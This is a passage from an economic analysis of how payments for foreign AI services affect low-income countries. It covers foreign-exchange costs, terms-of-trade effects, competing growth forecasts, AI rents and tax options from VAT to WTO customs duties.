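| Remittance fees | $40 million |
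| AI payments that leave, today's level | $3 million |

Today's outflow would pay for less than five hours of imports. The $80 million in the worked case costs as much as an 11% rise in fuel prices. Poor countries feel shocks of that size. Rwanda's growth is slowing from 9.4% in 2025 to less than 7% in 2026, and Africanews (2026) reports that the IMF attributes this to high oil and fertiliser prices. To help, the IMF is lending Rwanda $250 million over 38 months, or about $79 million a year.

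The $80 million buys something new, whereas a fuel price shock makes a country pay more for the same fuel. Aid and remittances are income that a country receives without selling anything, so a cut in aid should be compared with the net transfer, after counting what AI use adds. In the worked case, that was a loss of $5 million, or $30 million if a third of firms' gains came from other residents. Both are much smaller than the aid Madagascar lost in a single year.

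Debt service needs a similar adjustment, because repaying principal also reduces what a country owes. In low- and middle-income countries other than China, interest made up 32% of governments' foreign debt payments in 2024, according to CEPR's *The Cost of Debt in a Time of Overlapping Crises*. At that share, the imaginary economy pays about $115–160 million a year in interest, which is up to twice the outflow in the worked case and less than half the outflow in the largest case.

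### When dollars are scarce

Buyers of foreign AI need dollars, which are scarce in many poor countries. *Emerging debt challenges for developing countries* (Diwan, London and Morgan, 2026) describes shortages of foreign exchange as a central feature of debt distress. Mien and Butail find that a small external deficit in a poor country usually reflects a lack of willing lenders rather than good management. Remittances, aid and foreign direct investment financed 99% of the deficits they studied, and aid has been falling since 2024.

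Suppose a central bank sells dollars at 1,000 units of local currency but doesn't have enough for everyone, and importers who can't get them there pay 1,250 on the parallel market. A pharmacist will pay that much because her customers will pay at least 1,250 for the medicine a dollar buys. If the bank instead sells a dollar to someone who spends it on AI, the country gives up medicine worth 1,250 units. The real cost to the country is 25% higher than the 1,000 units the AI subscriber pays.

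With this premium, the $80 million that leaves in the worked case costs the country as much as $100 million would at the official rate. To break even, AI use then has to add $1 for each dollar paid, up from 80 cents. The break-even return rises from 40 to 50 cents if 60% of the payment stays in the country, and from 25 to 31 cents if 75% stays. The loss in the worked case rises from $5 million to $25 million.

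The premium also raises the value of any dollars that AI helps a country earn or save. If a clothing exporter uses AI to win foreign orders, its extra dollars are worth 25% more too. The break-even return stays at 80 cents if all the new income comes in dollars, and rises to about 89 cents if half of it does.

A street rate usually overstates the true value of a dollar, because the rate at which everyone could buy dollars would lie between the official and street rates. But the gap between those two rates can be much wider than 25%, as it has been in Malawi. If dollars were worth twice the official rate, AI use would have to return $1.60 per dollar paid, more than the middle value from the trials.

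A government could borrow the dollars instead. The poorest countries paid an average of 8.2% on new loans from private lenders in 2025, the highest rate since 1989, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026). If the imaginary economy borrowed $80 million every year at that rate, and also borrowed the interest, it would owe about $1.2 billion after ten years, or 6% of its current GDP. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, the interest rate rises with a country's debt, which would make the total larger.

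### When exports do not grow

A country that cannot borrow has to earn the dollars it spends on AI or give up other imports. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models such an economy, with export industries, local services such as accounting, and personal work that only people can do. Firms hand tasks to foreign AI agents when agents cost less than workers. Wages then fall to a floor below which people would rather not work. Once wages reach that floor, using more agents in local services leaves some people without paid work.

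If these firms pay foreigners $1 more for agents and the country's exports don't grow, residents have to spend $1 less on other tradable goods. In Brazil, whose national accounts Levy Yeyati uses, tradables make up about 36% of household spending, so total income has to fall by about $2.75 before people buy $1 less of them. In a poorer country, where food and other tradables might make up 60%, income would fall by about $1.70. At that share, the $80 million in the worked case would reduce income by $133 million, or 0.7% of GDP.

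People may still be able to buy more than before, because agents make local services cheaper. Whether they can depends on how much of the saving the foreign supplier keeps. With Brazil's figures, output at constant prices falls if agents in local services cost more than about 15% of what people would cost for the same work. In export industries the limit is about 66%, because exporters can use the savings to sell more abroad and earn the dollars that pay for the agents. The Kampala firm that spent $100 on AI and dropped a $300 designer paid 33% of the designer's cost, which is above the limit for local services but well below the limit for exports.

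The export growth needed to keep income steady can be large. If agents took over a quarter of the tasks in Brazil's local services and none elsewhere, Levy Yeyati's formula implies that output of tradable goods and services would have to grow by 12%.

All of this assumes that people who lose work stay without it. In the same model at full employment, agents that cut costs raise output. Few people in low-income countries can afford to stop working, and someone who loses an office job will probably trade or farm for less money. Losses in these countries probably fall between those in the two versions of the model. The model also uses 2014 accounts for Brazil, which is much richer than any low-income economy.

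### Which inputs drive the answer?

The return on AI use determines whether the country gains or loses, and the amount it spends determines by how much. If payments are $100 million and 20% of that stays at home, raising the return from zero to $4 per dollar, the full range from the trials, increases national income by $400 million. Raising the retained share from 20% to 75% adds $55 million. Losing $32 million of exports has a smaller effect, and a 25% premium on the dollar costs $20 million.

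When returns are low, the share of the payment that stays in the country can determine whether it gains or loses. If AI adds 50 cents per dollar spent, the country loses $30 million when 20% of the payment stays, but gains $10 million when 60% stays. If AI adds $1.50 per dollar, the country gains in either case.

The price of AI could also rise if using it makes a country more dependent on it. In Levy Yeyati's model, a supplier's price reflects what the customer would pay people to do the same job. Suppose people would charge $300 for a job that costs the supplier $10, and the supplier can claim 30% of the difference, so it charges $97. If local firms stop training people for this work and the human price rises to $400, the supplier can charge $127 when the contract comes up for renewal, even though its costs haven't changed. But if a rival offers the same service for $105, including the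 cost of switching, the first supplier cannot charge more than that.

None of the cases covers an economy in which AI does most of the work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) subtracts foreigners' share of AI income from the income of a country's residents. If AI services earned 10% of the income produced in a country and foreigners owned 90% of those services, 9% of that income would go abroad, several times the largest case in the table. Growiec and colleagues expect an even larger share of income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, of which poor countries have very few.

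### Where is a loss plausible?

No low-income economy can lose much through its own AI payments at today's level of spending. Burundi, for example, pays little for AI and has hardly any office work to lose.

Countries that sell office services abroad have far more at stake, though most of them are not low-income. If the Philippines lost a tenth of its $40 billion in outsourcing revenue, AI use at home would have to add about $4.5 billion to offset that loss and the country's payments to OpenAI, on Quach and Huang's highest estimate of those payments. That is nearly $8 for each dollar paid to OpenAI. Low-income economies such as Rwanda and Uganda would move closer to this position if they built the service industries they want.

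AI abroad could lower the income of countries that export no services by reducing the remittances their migrants send home. In Tajikistan, a lower-middle-income country, a 1% fall in remittances would cost 0.48% of GDP, more than the whole outflow in the worked case. Murugan and colleagues warn that governments which plan around remittances may overlook this effect.

The low-income economies most likely to lose from AI payments themselves are those that ration dollars and where households or government offices do most of the buying. Malawi could fit that description if spending grew. Firms there would need unusually good returns to cover both the premium on the dollar and payments that add nothing to measured income. Quach and Huang see a similar risk for countries that contribute little to supplying AI and are poorly prepared to use it, as is true of most low-income economies. A country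 such as Rwanda, where dollars are easier to get, could pay the same amount and gain overall if its exporters were among the main buyers.

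## Why do published forecasts disagree?

Forecasts of what AI will do to poorer countries range from a small gain to incomes 80% lower than they could have been. They differ partly because forecasters measure different things. Suppose AI raises income per person from $600 to $700 in a poor country and from $50,000 to $75,000 in a rich one. The poor country has gained $100, but the rich country is now 107 times as rich, up from 83. If quicker adoption would have taken the poor country to $1,000, it also has a shortfall of $300. A forecaster could truthfully report a gain, a widening gap or a shortfall. The poor country has lost income only if it ends up below $600, and few forecasters predict that.

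The rest of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how fast poor countries adopt it, whether AI companies keep earning economic rent, and who owns those companies.

### Adding up tasks

The most cautious forecasts start from experiments on single tasks. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates gains for the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For each industry, it multiplies three numbers: the gain from doing a task with AI, the share of the industry's tasks that AI can speed up, and the expected rise over ten years in the share of firms using AI. It sets the gain per task at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates.

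Suppose AI raises productivity by 30% on the tasks it can speed up. If it can speed up half the tasks in banking, and the share of banks using it rises by 40 percentage points, banking becomes 30% × 50% × 40% = 6% more productive. If it can speed up a tenth of farm tasks, and the share of farms using it rises by 10 points, farming becomes 30% × 10% × 10% = 0.3% more productive. An economy that is mostly farming therefore gains much less than one that is mostly banking.

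Filippucci and colleagues then put these gains into a model of trade between 76 countries. Industries that become more productive cut their prices, so a country can gain from cheaper imports even if it uses little AI. But its exporters lose customers to rivals whose prices have fallen.

In the study's central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of income per person in OECD countries. Indonesia and South Africa gain 0.05 to 0.25 points across the scenarios. If one country adopts no AI while all the others do, the median gain for an OECD country in that position is only about 0.03 points a year, or 0.3% over the decade, because lost sales nearly cancel the benefit of cheaper imports. The study has no results for low-income economies, and even its figures for current AI use in Latin America are estimated from other data.

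The IMF's estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over a decade also depends on AI spreading beyond firms that are already online. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (allAfrica, 2026), by three economists from the IMF's African department, puts the gain at only 0.2% at current levels of preparedness. The twentyfold difference comes from how widely people use AI rather than how good it is.

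The World Bank applies task-based estimates to groups of countries. In its most optimistic case for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain, from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in emerging and developing economies. In rich countries, the gain is three times as large, from 1.2% to 3.6%. Most of the output in emerging and developing economies comes from middle-income countries such as China and India, so the group's figures are a poor guide to low-income countries such as Burundi.

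The World Bank also cites a WTO estimate that AI could increase world trade by 34–37% by 2040, partly by cutting the cost of translation, customs clearance and logistics. More trade does not mean that every country earns more from it. Quach and Huang cite an estimate that imports meet up to 78% of AI demand in net-importing countries. That figure also doesn't measure whether a country gains overall, and buyers may still gain more than they pay.

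### Does AI replace office workers or factory workers?

AI can also lower a country's income by reducing the value of its exports. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain this effect using the *terms of trade*, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Suppose a country sells a million shirts at $5 each and buys rice at $500 a tonne. The income from the shirts buys 10,000 tonnes. If automated factories elsewhere push the price of a shirt down to $4.50, the income from the same number of shirts buys 9,000 tonnes, and the country is poorer.

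Automation can raise or lower wages, because it increases total output but reduces workers' share of it. In a basic model where machines and workers divide the world's tasks, suppose machines do 40% of the tasks and there are three units of capital per worker. If machines' share of the tasks rises to 50%, world output rises by 12%, but workers' share of output falls from 60% to 50%, so wages fall by 7%. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change raises output by 26% and wages by 5%.

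Wages fall if capital per worker is below e^(1/(1 − α)), where α is the share of tasks that machines do. In this example the threshold is about 5.3. A country that owns no capital and depends on exporting labour-intensive goods suffers the full fall in wages.

The loss may not last, because automation makes capital more profitable and investors build more of it. In the example, they would keep investing until capital per worker reached about 5.8 units and the return on capital was back where it started. Wages would then be 30% higher than before the automation. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers can still lose in the long run if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, whose owners may then take the gains. Exporters of oil or metals can also lose, since AI that helps factories use less of these materials can lower their price.

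Korinek and Stiglitz worried mainly about machines that replace unskilled labour. Recent AI has mostly done office work, which is better for the poorest countries. In the trade model of Filippucci and colleagues, prices fall most in finance, computing and professional services, and least in farming, construction and simple manufacturing such as textiles.

Suppose the imaginary economy, with its GDP of $20 billion, exports $5 billion of clothes and crops and imports $5 billion of other goods and services. If AI lowers its export prices by 1% and its import prices by 3%, it gains $100 million a year. If robots later make clothes cheaper, so that export prices fall by 3% and import prices by 1%, it loses $100 million a year. Either amount is more than the $80 million of AI payments that leave the country in the worked case. A mineral exporter may do worse than a clothing exporter. Buyers switch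 easily between suppliers of the same metal, so prices fall further when rivals become more productive.

Forecasters also disagree about how much work AI can do. Filippucci and colleagues base their slow scenario on what language models could do in 2023. Growiec and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months. At that pace, task length grew about 35-fold between 2023 and 2026, so the slow scenario is out of date for office work.

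The range is wider for physical work. In the World Bank's moderate scenario, AI can affect 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. If it also learns routine manual work, the share passes 50%. That would bring larger productivity gains, and it would also expose countries that now export little office work to the danger Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

### What does it cost to be ten years late?

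The largest projected income losses come from *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It models an economy as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. In its scenario, machines take over nearly all tasks in rich countries within 15 years, and growth there rises to 18% a year. Poor countries go through the same change ten years later. After 25 years, average income in developing countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

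Most of this follows from compound growth. An economy that grows by 18% a year becomes about five times as large in ten years, so a country that starts ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay. Ordinary growth during the wait makes the difference a little smaller. If AI raised growth only from 3% to 5%, the same delay would leave income about 18% lower, not 80% lower.

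The essay gives four reasons for the delay. Office work, which AI will probably automate first, is a larger part of rich economies. Poor countries have less money for machines and pay more to borrow it. They also have less of what machines need, such as reliable power, internet access and skilled managers. Their wages are low, so machines save employers less. For example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run would save an employer $15,000 in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000, it would lose the employer $48,000. Employers in Malawi will therefore wait until robots are much cheaper.

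If the cost of machines halves every three years and a poor country faces a cost ten times less favourable than a rich one, it has to wait 3.3 halvings, or about ten years, for its cost to become as favourable as the rich country's is today. If the cost halved every year, the wait would be 3.3 years, and the income shortfall at 18% annual growth would be about 40%.

Past technologies give some support for a long delay. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. These delays have shortened over time, but the gap in how much countries use a technology after it arrives has widened. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Chatbots have spread much faster. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release. But the essay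 is about uses like running a factory with AI, which is very different from asking a chatbot a question.

The central case also depends on robots doing most physical work. The essay concedes that if AI automates only office work, the outcome for poor countries would be very different, because their young workforces could specialise in physical work for export. Coefficient Giving's case and the better-case terms of trade therefore rest on different assumptions about how much physical work robots will do.

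Even in the central case, developing countries go through the same boom later and end up far richer than they are today. The essay values the income they miss at $1.2 quadrillion in today's money, or about 11 years of current world output. The shortfall might later shrink if AI's boost to growth fades and latecomers catch up, or it might become permanent. One reason to worry is that Britain was about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is now about 25 times as rich, although Mali also grew.

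Other forecasters expect the gap between countries to widen even without such rapid growth. The United Nations Development Programme has warned that AI could start a new era of divergence, after about fifty years in which poorer countries were catching up. The World Bank sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries. In its baseline projection, the share of people who use AI is 24 percentage points higher in rich countries than in other countries today, and that gap grows to 46 points by 2035.

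On the World Bank's figures, uncertainty about the speed of AI adoption matters about as much as uncertainty about technical progress. Switching from its slower adoption path to its faster one less than doubles AI use, while switching from moderate to rapid technical progress roughly doubles the share of exposed jobs. The Bank concludes that adoption speed will matter more, because by 2035 rapid adoption could raise AI use 20-fold, while rapid technical progress would raise the number of exposed jobs only fourfold. But even its slower adoption path raises AI use more than tenfold.

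### Who earns the rent?

AI can bring wages in rich and poor countries closer together while the countries' incomes move apart. This can happen in the Heckscher–Ohlin model, a standard theory in which countries trade because they have different mixes of workers and other resources. The numbers below are invented.

The model world has 100 workers: 20 in the North, 12 of them skilled, and 80 in the South, 16 of them skilled. World output is $10,000 × √(skilled work × unskilled work), so skilled and unskilled work each earn half of all income. Because the two blocs trade freely, the same kind of worker earns the same wage in both. Skilled workers are scarcer, so they earn about $8,000 a year, while unskilled workers earn about $3,100.

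An AI company then offers to do a skilled worker's job for $5,000 a year. Doing the job costs the company $2,500 in chips and electricity. Firms buy enough AI to do the work of 100 skilled workers. People move to the work that AI can't do, where they also earn $5,000, so wages become equal in the two blocs. But the company earns a rent of $250,000. If the North owns 80% of the company, the rent adds $10,000 to each Northerner's income and $625 to each Southerner's.

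| | Before AI | AI sold for $5,000, South owns 20% | AI sold at cost, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a skilled worker | $8,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Wage of an unskilled worker | $3,100 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Average income, North | $6,100 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Average income, South | $4,100 | $5,600 | $10,000 |
| North's income relative to South's | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1 |

To keep the gap at 1.5 to 1, the South would have to own 59% of the company. If the AI cost almost nothing to run but still sold for $5,000, nearly all of the price would be rent, and the South would have to own 66%. The threshold is high because the South would divide its share of the rent among four times as many people as the North.

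Average income in the South rises from $4,100 to $5,000 after AI, even if the South owns none of the company. But some Southerners lose, such as accountants and programmers, whose income falls from $8,000 to $5,000 plus any share of the rent they receive.

The gap depends on the company's power to charge twice its costs. If rivals drive the price down to $2,500, firms buy four times as much AI, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Everyone then earns $10,000, and the gap disappears because there is no monopoly profit left to own. The South is far better off than with a 20% share of the monopoly, while the North is worse off than it was as the main owner.

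The two-thirds threshold comes from an example in which only skills make the North richer, so the gap starts at 1.5 to 1. Real gaps are much larger because countries also differ in infrastructure, institutions and capital. A poor country needs a smaller share of the rent to keep a larger gap from growing, so two-thirds should not be a target for real countries.

Coefficient Giving estimates that the 5.4 billion people in developing countries outside China have an average income of $4,200, which adds up to about 21% of world output. If AI left the distribution of all other income unchanged, these countries would need 21% of AI rents to keep their share of world income. Low-income economies produce only about 0.5% of world output, so they would need about the same share of the rents. If 30% of the $150 billion the world spends on AI each year were rent, their share would be roughly $250 million,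 more than twice what they now pay for AI. They would need less if wages converged as in the example.

### Will the rent last?

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes an economy in which foreign owners of AI collect rent worth about an eighth of output. That share is about a hundred times the share of world output now spent on AI. According to the paper, the figure is an assumption rather than an estimate, the leading developers still lose money, and the rent would shrink if their models became interchangeable.

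Korinek and Stiglitz give reasons why the rent might last. A developer pays a large fixed cost to create an AI system and can then serve more customers at almost no extra cost, so one firm can supply a very large market. Data from existing customers also helps the firm improve its product. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a few "superstar countries" could collect all the rent from AI.

The argument about costs suited the software of 2021 better than today's models, because each request now takes computing power, which is Anthropic's largest cost. Close competition between open-weight and closed models also makes it hard for a developer to keep prices far above costs. The case for lasting rent is stronger for chips, given Nvidia's high margins.

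Growiec and colleagues have a different reason for expecting the owners of computers and robots to earn the most in the long run. Developers can copy AI software onto every available machine, so software stops being scarce and its share of income falls towards zero. Before that happens, software's share may rise sharply, so a country could face large payments to developers for some years. If people remain necessary for some tasks, however, they keep a large part of all income.

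This changes which assets a country would need to own. If competition eliminated the rent earned by today's AI developers, a share in those companies would lose its value while the owners of chips and data centres earned more.

### What the forecasts leave out

Most of these forecasts do not subtract what poor countries pay AI companies. Filippucci and colleagues deliberately leave out the cost of AI because they expect competition to pass the gains on to users over ten years, unless strong monopolies emerge. Their method would count the Kampala delivery firm's gain as the full $300 it saves, instead of the $200 left after it pays for the AI.

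| Forecast | Main result | Subtracts AI payments? | Poor countries end up poorer than before? | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues | Income growth 0.1–0.95 points a year higher in OECD countries | No | No | Adopt AI at home and keep digital trade open |
| IMF economists in allAfrica | GDP 0.2% to 4% higher after a decade in sub-Saharan Africa | No separate figure | No | Power, broadband, skills and regional cooperation |
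| World Bank | Gains everywhere, larger in rich countries | No | No | Adopt existing AI, adapt it to local needs, and only later build advanced models |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Lower prices for exports that rely on cheap labour or raw materials | No, though they discuss rent | Possibly | New global rules on tax, competition and intellectual property |
| Coefficient Giving | Income at a fifth of the no-delay level after 25 years | No | No | Speed up productive use of AI in poor countries |

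Leaving out AI payments matters more when the forecast gain is small. Suppose the IMF economists' lower figure of 0.2% applied to low-income economies and did not already allow for these payments. At today's level of spending, payments would be 0.02% of GDP, or a tenth of the gain. If people there used ChatGPT at the rate seen in lower-middle-income economies, payments would be about 0.13% of GDP, or nearly two thirds of the gain. If the gain were 4%, payments of that size would take only about 3% of it.

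Payments therefore matter most where people pay for AI but firms and farms get little out of it. This could happen in a country that follows the advice to adopt AI but lacks the power supply, skills and records that make it useful. None of the forecasts in the table covers this case, because in all of them more adoption brings more productivity.

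## Can taxes and tariffs bring the money back?

On 1 November 2025, OpenAI began adding Nigeria's 7.5% value-added tax to its bills there. This raised the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription from 31,500 naira a month to 33,862.50, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *ChatGPT users in Nigeria to pay more as OpenAI adds 7.5% VAT* (2025). The Nigerian treasury now collects 2,362.50 naira of each monthly payment, or about 7%. But OpenAI still receives 31,500 naira, so each subscription sends as much money out of the country as before. A tax reduces the outflow only if the foreign seller accepts less or residents buy less.

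### Taxing the purchase

Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that falls mainly on households, because a registered business can subtract the VAT it pays on purchases from the VAT it owes on sales. A foreign seller registers with the tax authority, adds the tax to its customers' bills and sends the authority the money. The American cloud company DigitalOcean charges tax at 10% in Cambodia, 16% in Kenya and 18% in India, according to its *Tax Information by Country*. OpenAI also charges Kenya's 16%, and CIO Africa notes that users usually end up paying it.

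According to Nairametrics' *ChatGPT users in Nigeria to pay more* (2025), the Nigerian tax applies to all of OpenAI's paid services, so it covers metered access as well as subscriptions. Techsoma reports that VAT-registered firms may be able to recover it. India has a similar arrangement. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *GST no longer being charged after adding GST number in India*, a business owner reports that OpenAI stopped adding 18% to his credit purchases once he entered his business tax number. Small firms that aren't registered pay the full tax, as households do.

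Foreign platforms are a useful source of VAT. BusinessDay cites reports that Nigeria collected as much as 600 billion naira from them, about $380 million. At a 7.5% VAT rate, that would require sales of 8 trillion naira, or roughly $5 billion. Sales that high are implausible for one year, so the 600 billion naira probably covers several years or includes other taxes.

There is a good case for charging VAT on AI, even though the tax doesn't bring money back. It applies equally to foreign and local chatbots, and it falls on subscribers, who are mostly better off than their neighbours and would get a tax break if AI were exempt.

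### Taxing the seller

Under traditional rules, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or staff there. An AI developer can serve customers in Uganda without either. Governments have found three ways around this rule.

The oldest option is a withholding tax. The Kampala delivery firm would deduct a percentage from its payment to the AI developer and hand it to the Ugandan treasury. Uganda's usual rate on payments to foreigners is 15%. A student paying by card can't deduct anything, so in practice the tax reaches firms and government offices but not households.

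A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue a foreign company earns from a country's users. Uganda introduced one at 5% in 2023. Kenya charged 1.5% until the end of 2024, then replaced it with a tax on "significant economic presence", which treats having users in Kenya like having an office there. The new tax assumes that 10% of a company's Kenyan revenue is profit and takes 30% of that, or 3% of revenue, even if the company loses money.

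In 2025 Kenya extended the tax from digital marketplaces to all services delivered over the internet, according to PwC, and removed the exemption for foreign companies with Kenyan sales below 5 million shillings, according to ENSafrica. Kenya Revenue Authority's draft *The Income Tax (Significant Economic Presence Tax) Regulations, 2025* (2025), published that September, lists "artificial intelligence services" among the things to tax. The draft counts users as Kenyan if they connect from Kenya, pay with a Kenyan card, have a Kenyan phone code or give a Kenyan address. If a company doesn't pay, the tax authority can order banks and customers to deduct the tax for it.

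The same draft exempts foreign companies that sell digital services to an airline in which the government owns at least 45%, a description that fits Kenya Airways. The exemption would do little for the airline if foreign companies bore the tax themselves, so the drafters seem to have expected them to pass it on.

Nigeria began taxing significant economic presence in 2020, before Kenya. For several years the tax authority usually assumed a 20% profit margin and taxed it at 30%, or 6% of revenue. The Nigeria Tax Act, in force since January 2026, still taxes significant economic presence and sets a minimum tax of 4% of Nigerian income where no withholding tax applies.

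Kenya also came close to putting a much larger tax on business use of AI. Its 2026 finance bill would have treated payments for using a "proprietary digital platform" as royalties, on which foreigners pay 20% withholding tax. That wording could easily have covered pay-per-use access to an AI model. Parliament narrowed the wording to payment-card networks, according to ALN Kenya's *Analysis of the Tax Changes Introduced by the Finance Act, 2026* (2026). AI buyers may still pay a little more, because most of them pay by card.

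### Who ends up paying?

Suppose Uganda applies its 15% withholding tax to the Kampala firm's $100 AI bill. Cloud and software contracts often contain a *gross-up clause*, which requires the customer to pay enough that the seller still receives its full price after tax. Under such a clause, the firm must pay $117.65, of which 15%, or $17.65, goes to the treasury and $100 goes to the seller. The treasury's gain therefore comes entirely from the firm.

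The firm saves $300 by using AI, so it still gains $182.35 after the tax and will keep buying. Uganda as a whole gains $200, as it did without the tax. But a firm that saves only $110 would gain $10 without the tax and lose $7.65 with it. That firm would stop using AI, so Uganda would lose the $10 gain and the treasury would collect no tax from the firm.

Uganda does better if the seller accepts $85. The firm still pays $100 and saves $300, the treasury collects $15, and Uganda gains $215. Anthropic could probably afford this, since it spends $58 of every $100 it earns on computing. Whether a seller would accept less depends on how much of its price is rent and on whether it sets a separate price for Uganda.

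A monthly subscription shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose 4,000 Ugandans would subscribe if the service were free, and each $1 added to the price would reduce that number by 100. One seller spends $4 on each subscriber, has no rivals and charges Ugandans $22, the price that maximizes its profit. Another spends $22 on each subscriber and charges the same $22, because competitors would undercut anything higher. Uganda then imposes a 15% withholding tax, collected through the banks.

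| | Seller with a large rent | Seller with no rent |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the tax | $22.00 | $22.00 |
| Price after the tax | $22.35 | $25.88 |
| Subscribers before the tax | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Subscribers after the tax | 1,765 | 1,412 |
| Tax revenue per month | $5,920 | $5,480 |
| Loss to users per month | $630 | $6,230 |
| Uganda's gain or loss per month | +$5,290 | −$750 |

The seller with a large rent bears about nine tenths of the tax, because raising the price much further would drive away too many profitable customers. The seller with no rent has to pass on all of it. OpenAI is in between. Its gross margin of 39% implies that a $20 subscription costs about $12 to serve. A seller with that cost and no close rivals would raise its price by about $1.06 in response to a $3.16 tax, so its customers would bear a third of the tax.

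This only works if the seller recalculates its price for Uganda, and few sellers would bother for so small a market. It is simpler to add the tax to the bill, as OpenAI did in Nigeria. Developers generally publish a single worldwide price in dollars for metered access. Subscription prices are more flexible. OpenAI bills in local currencies including the naira and the Tanzanian shilling, and BusinessDay reports that it sells Nigerians a cheaper plan for 7,000 naira a month. A company that already sets prices by country could absorb part of a tax, though the evidence from Nigeria suggests it wouldn't at first.

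The seller's own government sometimes bears the cost of the tax instead, because many countries let companies subtract income tax paid abroad from what they owe at home. A company without taxable profits has no tax bill at home to subtract it from, and OpenAI appears to be in that position for now.

Tax rules may drive small sellers away. A foreign company that earns $1,000 a month in Kenya owes $30 in significant economic presence tax, and under the draft rules it must also register or appoint a representative and file a return every month. Vellum's *The Evolving Digital Tax Landscape* notes that a single sale creates the obligation. OpenAI can easily handle that paperwork, but a small rival might block Kenyan users, which would leave them with less choice.

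A country short of dollars can benefit from buying less AI. In the earlier example, a dollar spent on AI cost the country 25% more than the subscriber paid for it. A 25% tax would make her pay the full cost, and she would cancel if AI wasn't worth that much to her. But the same argument applies to every import bought at the official rate, so it is a better argument for a more realistic exchange rate than for a special tax on AI.

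### How much could a poor country raise?

The table applies each tax to the imaginary economy with a GDP of $20 billion that pays $100 million a year for AI. It assumes that households pay half, that all the money goes to foreign sellers, that firms recover their VAT, and that nobody buys less.

| Tax | Payments it covers | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| VAT at 16% | Households' $50 million | $8 million |
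| Withholding tax at 15%, with gross-up | Firms' and offices' $50 million | $8.8 million |
| Significant economic presence tax at 3% | All $100 million | $3 million |
| Customs duty at 10% | All $100 million | $10 million |

A government that charged households VAT and the 3% tax, and charged firms withholding tax, would collect about $18 million, or 0.09% of GDP, mostly from its own residents. At today's payments of $4 million, it would collect about $730,000, which might not cover the cost of a good unit for taxing foreign companies. That unit would still be worth having, because the same rules cover advertising, streaming and app stores, on which people in poor countries spend far more than on AI.

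### Customs duties

A customs duty, unlike VAT, falls only on imports. In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge duties on "electronic transmissions", and they renewed the promise about every two years until it lapsed in March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. The US trade representative's office says in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members agreed to extend the promise to the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. According to Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), the two countries wanted the usual two years.

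In May, Turkey dropped its opposition to a temporary extension, but Brazil did not, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). The WTO's General Council met again in October and reached no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Meanwhile, some WTO members are keeping the ban among themselves. Junio (2026) counts 66 of them in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, with about 70% of world trade, and later counts give 67. Their e-commerce agreement permanently bans duties on electronic transmissions between them and takes effect once 45 of them ratify it. The United States hasn't joined. The United States, India, Pakistan and Brazil all dispute the agreement's status within the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Jose describes a separate pledge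 by 23 members not to charge one another these duties from 8 May 2026.

A low-income country outside these groups can now charge a duty on AI, unless another trade deal forbids it. Members never agreed whether the old ban covered such a duty. Some developing countries thought it applied only to the signal that carries a film or program, not to the content itself. Others, mostly richer members, thought it covered everything sent over a network, which would include a chatbot's answers. The European Union considers the question irrelevant for services, because customs duties don't apply to them.

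No country charged such a duty while the ban lasted, and Jose thinks the practical difficulties probably deterred them more than the ban did. The Kampala firm's 10,000 monthly messages may go to a server in Virginia one day and one in Frankfurt the next. Customs officers would have to decide what had crossed the border, when, where it came from and what it was worth. A government could tax the monthly invoice instead, but the duty would then in effect be a sales tax on foreign services.

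Researchers disagree about how much revenue the ban cost. The best-known estimate is in *Growing Trade in Electronic Transmissions* (2019) by Rashmi Banga, then an economist at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. She identified products that people used to import physically and now download, such as films, music, books, software and video games. She projected how fast imports of these products would have grown without the internet, then multiplied the gap between projected and actual imports by the highest tariffs that countries' WTO commitments allow. In a later paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, she extended the calculation to 2020. The OECD's *Understanding the Potential Scope, Definition and Impact of the WTO e-commerce Moratorium* (2023) reached a much less alarming conclusion.

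| | Banga | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue forgone | About $10 billion a year in developing countries, against $289 million in developed ones. $56 billion over 2017–2020 in the later paper | On average 0.68% of customs revenue, or 0.1% of government revenue |
| Conclusion | Developing countries bear nearly all the loss | The loss is small, and VAT can replace it |

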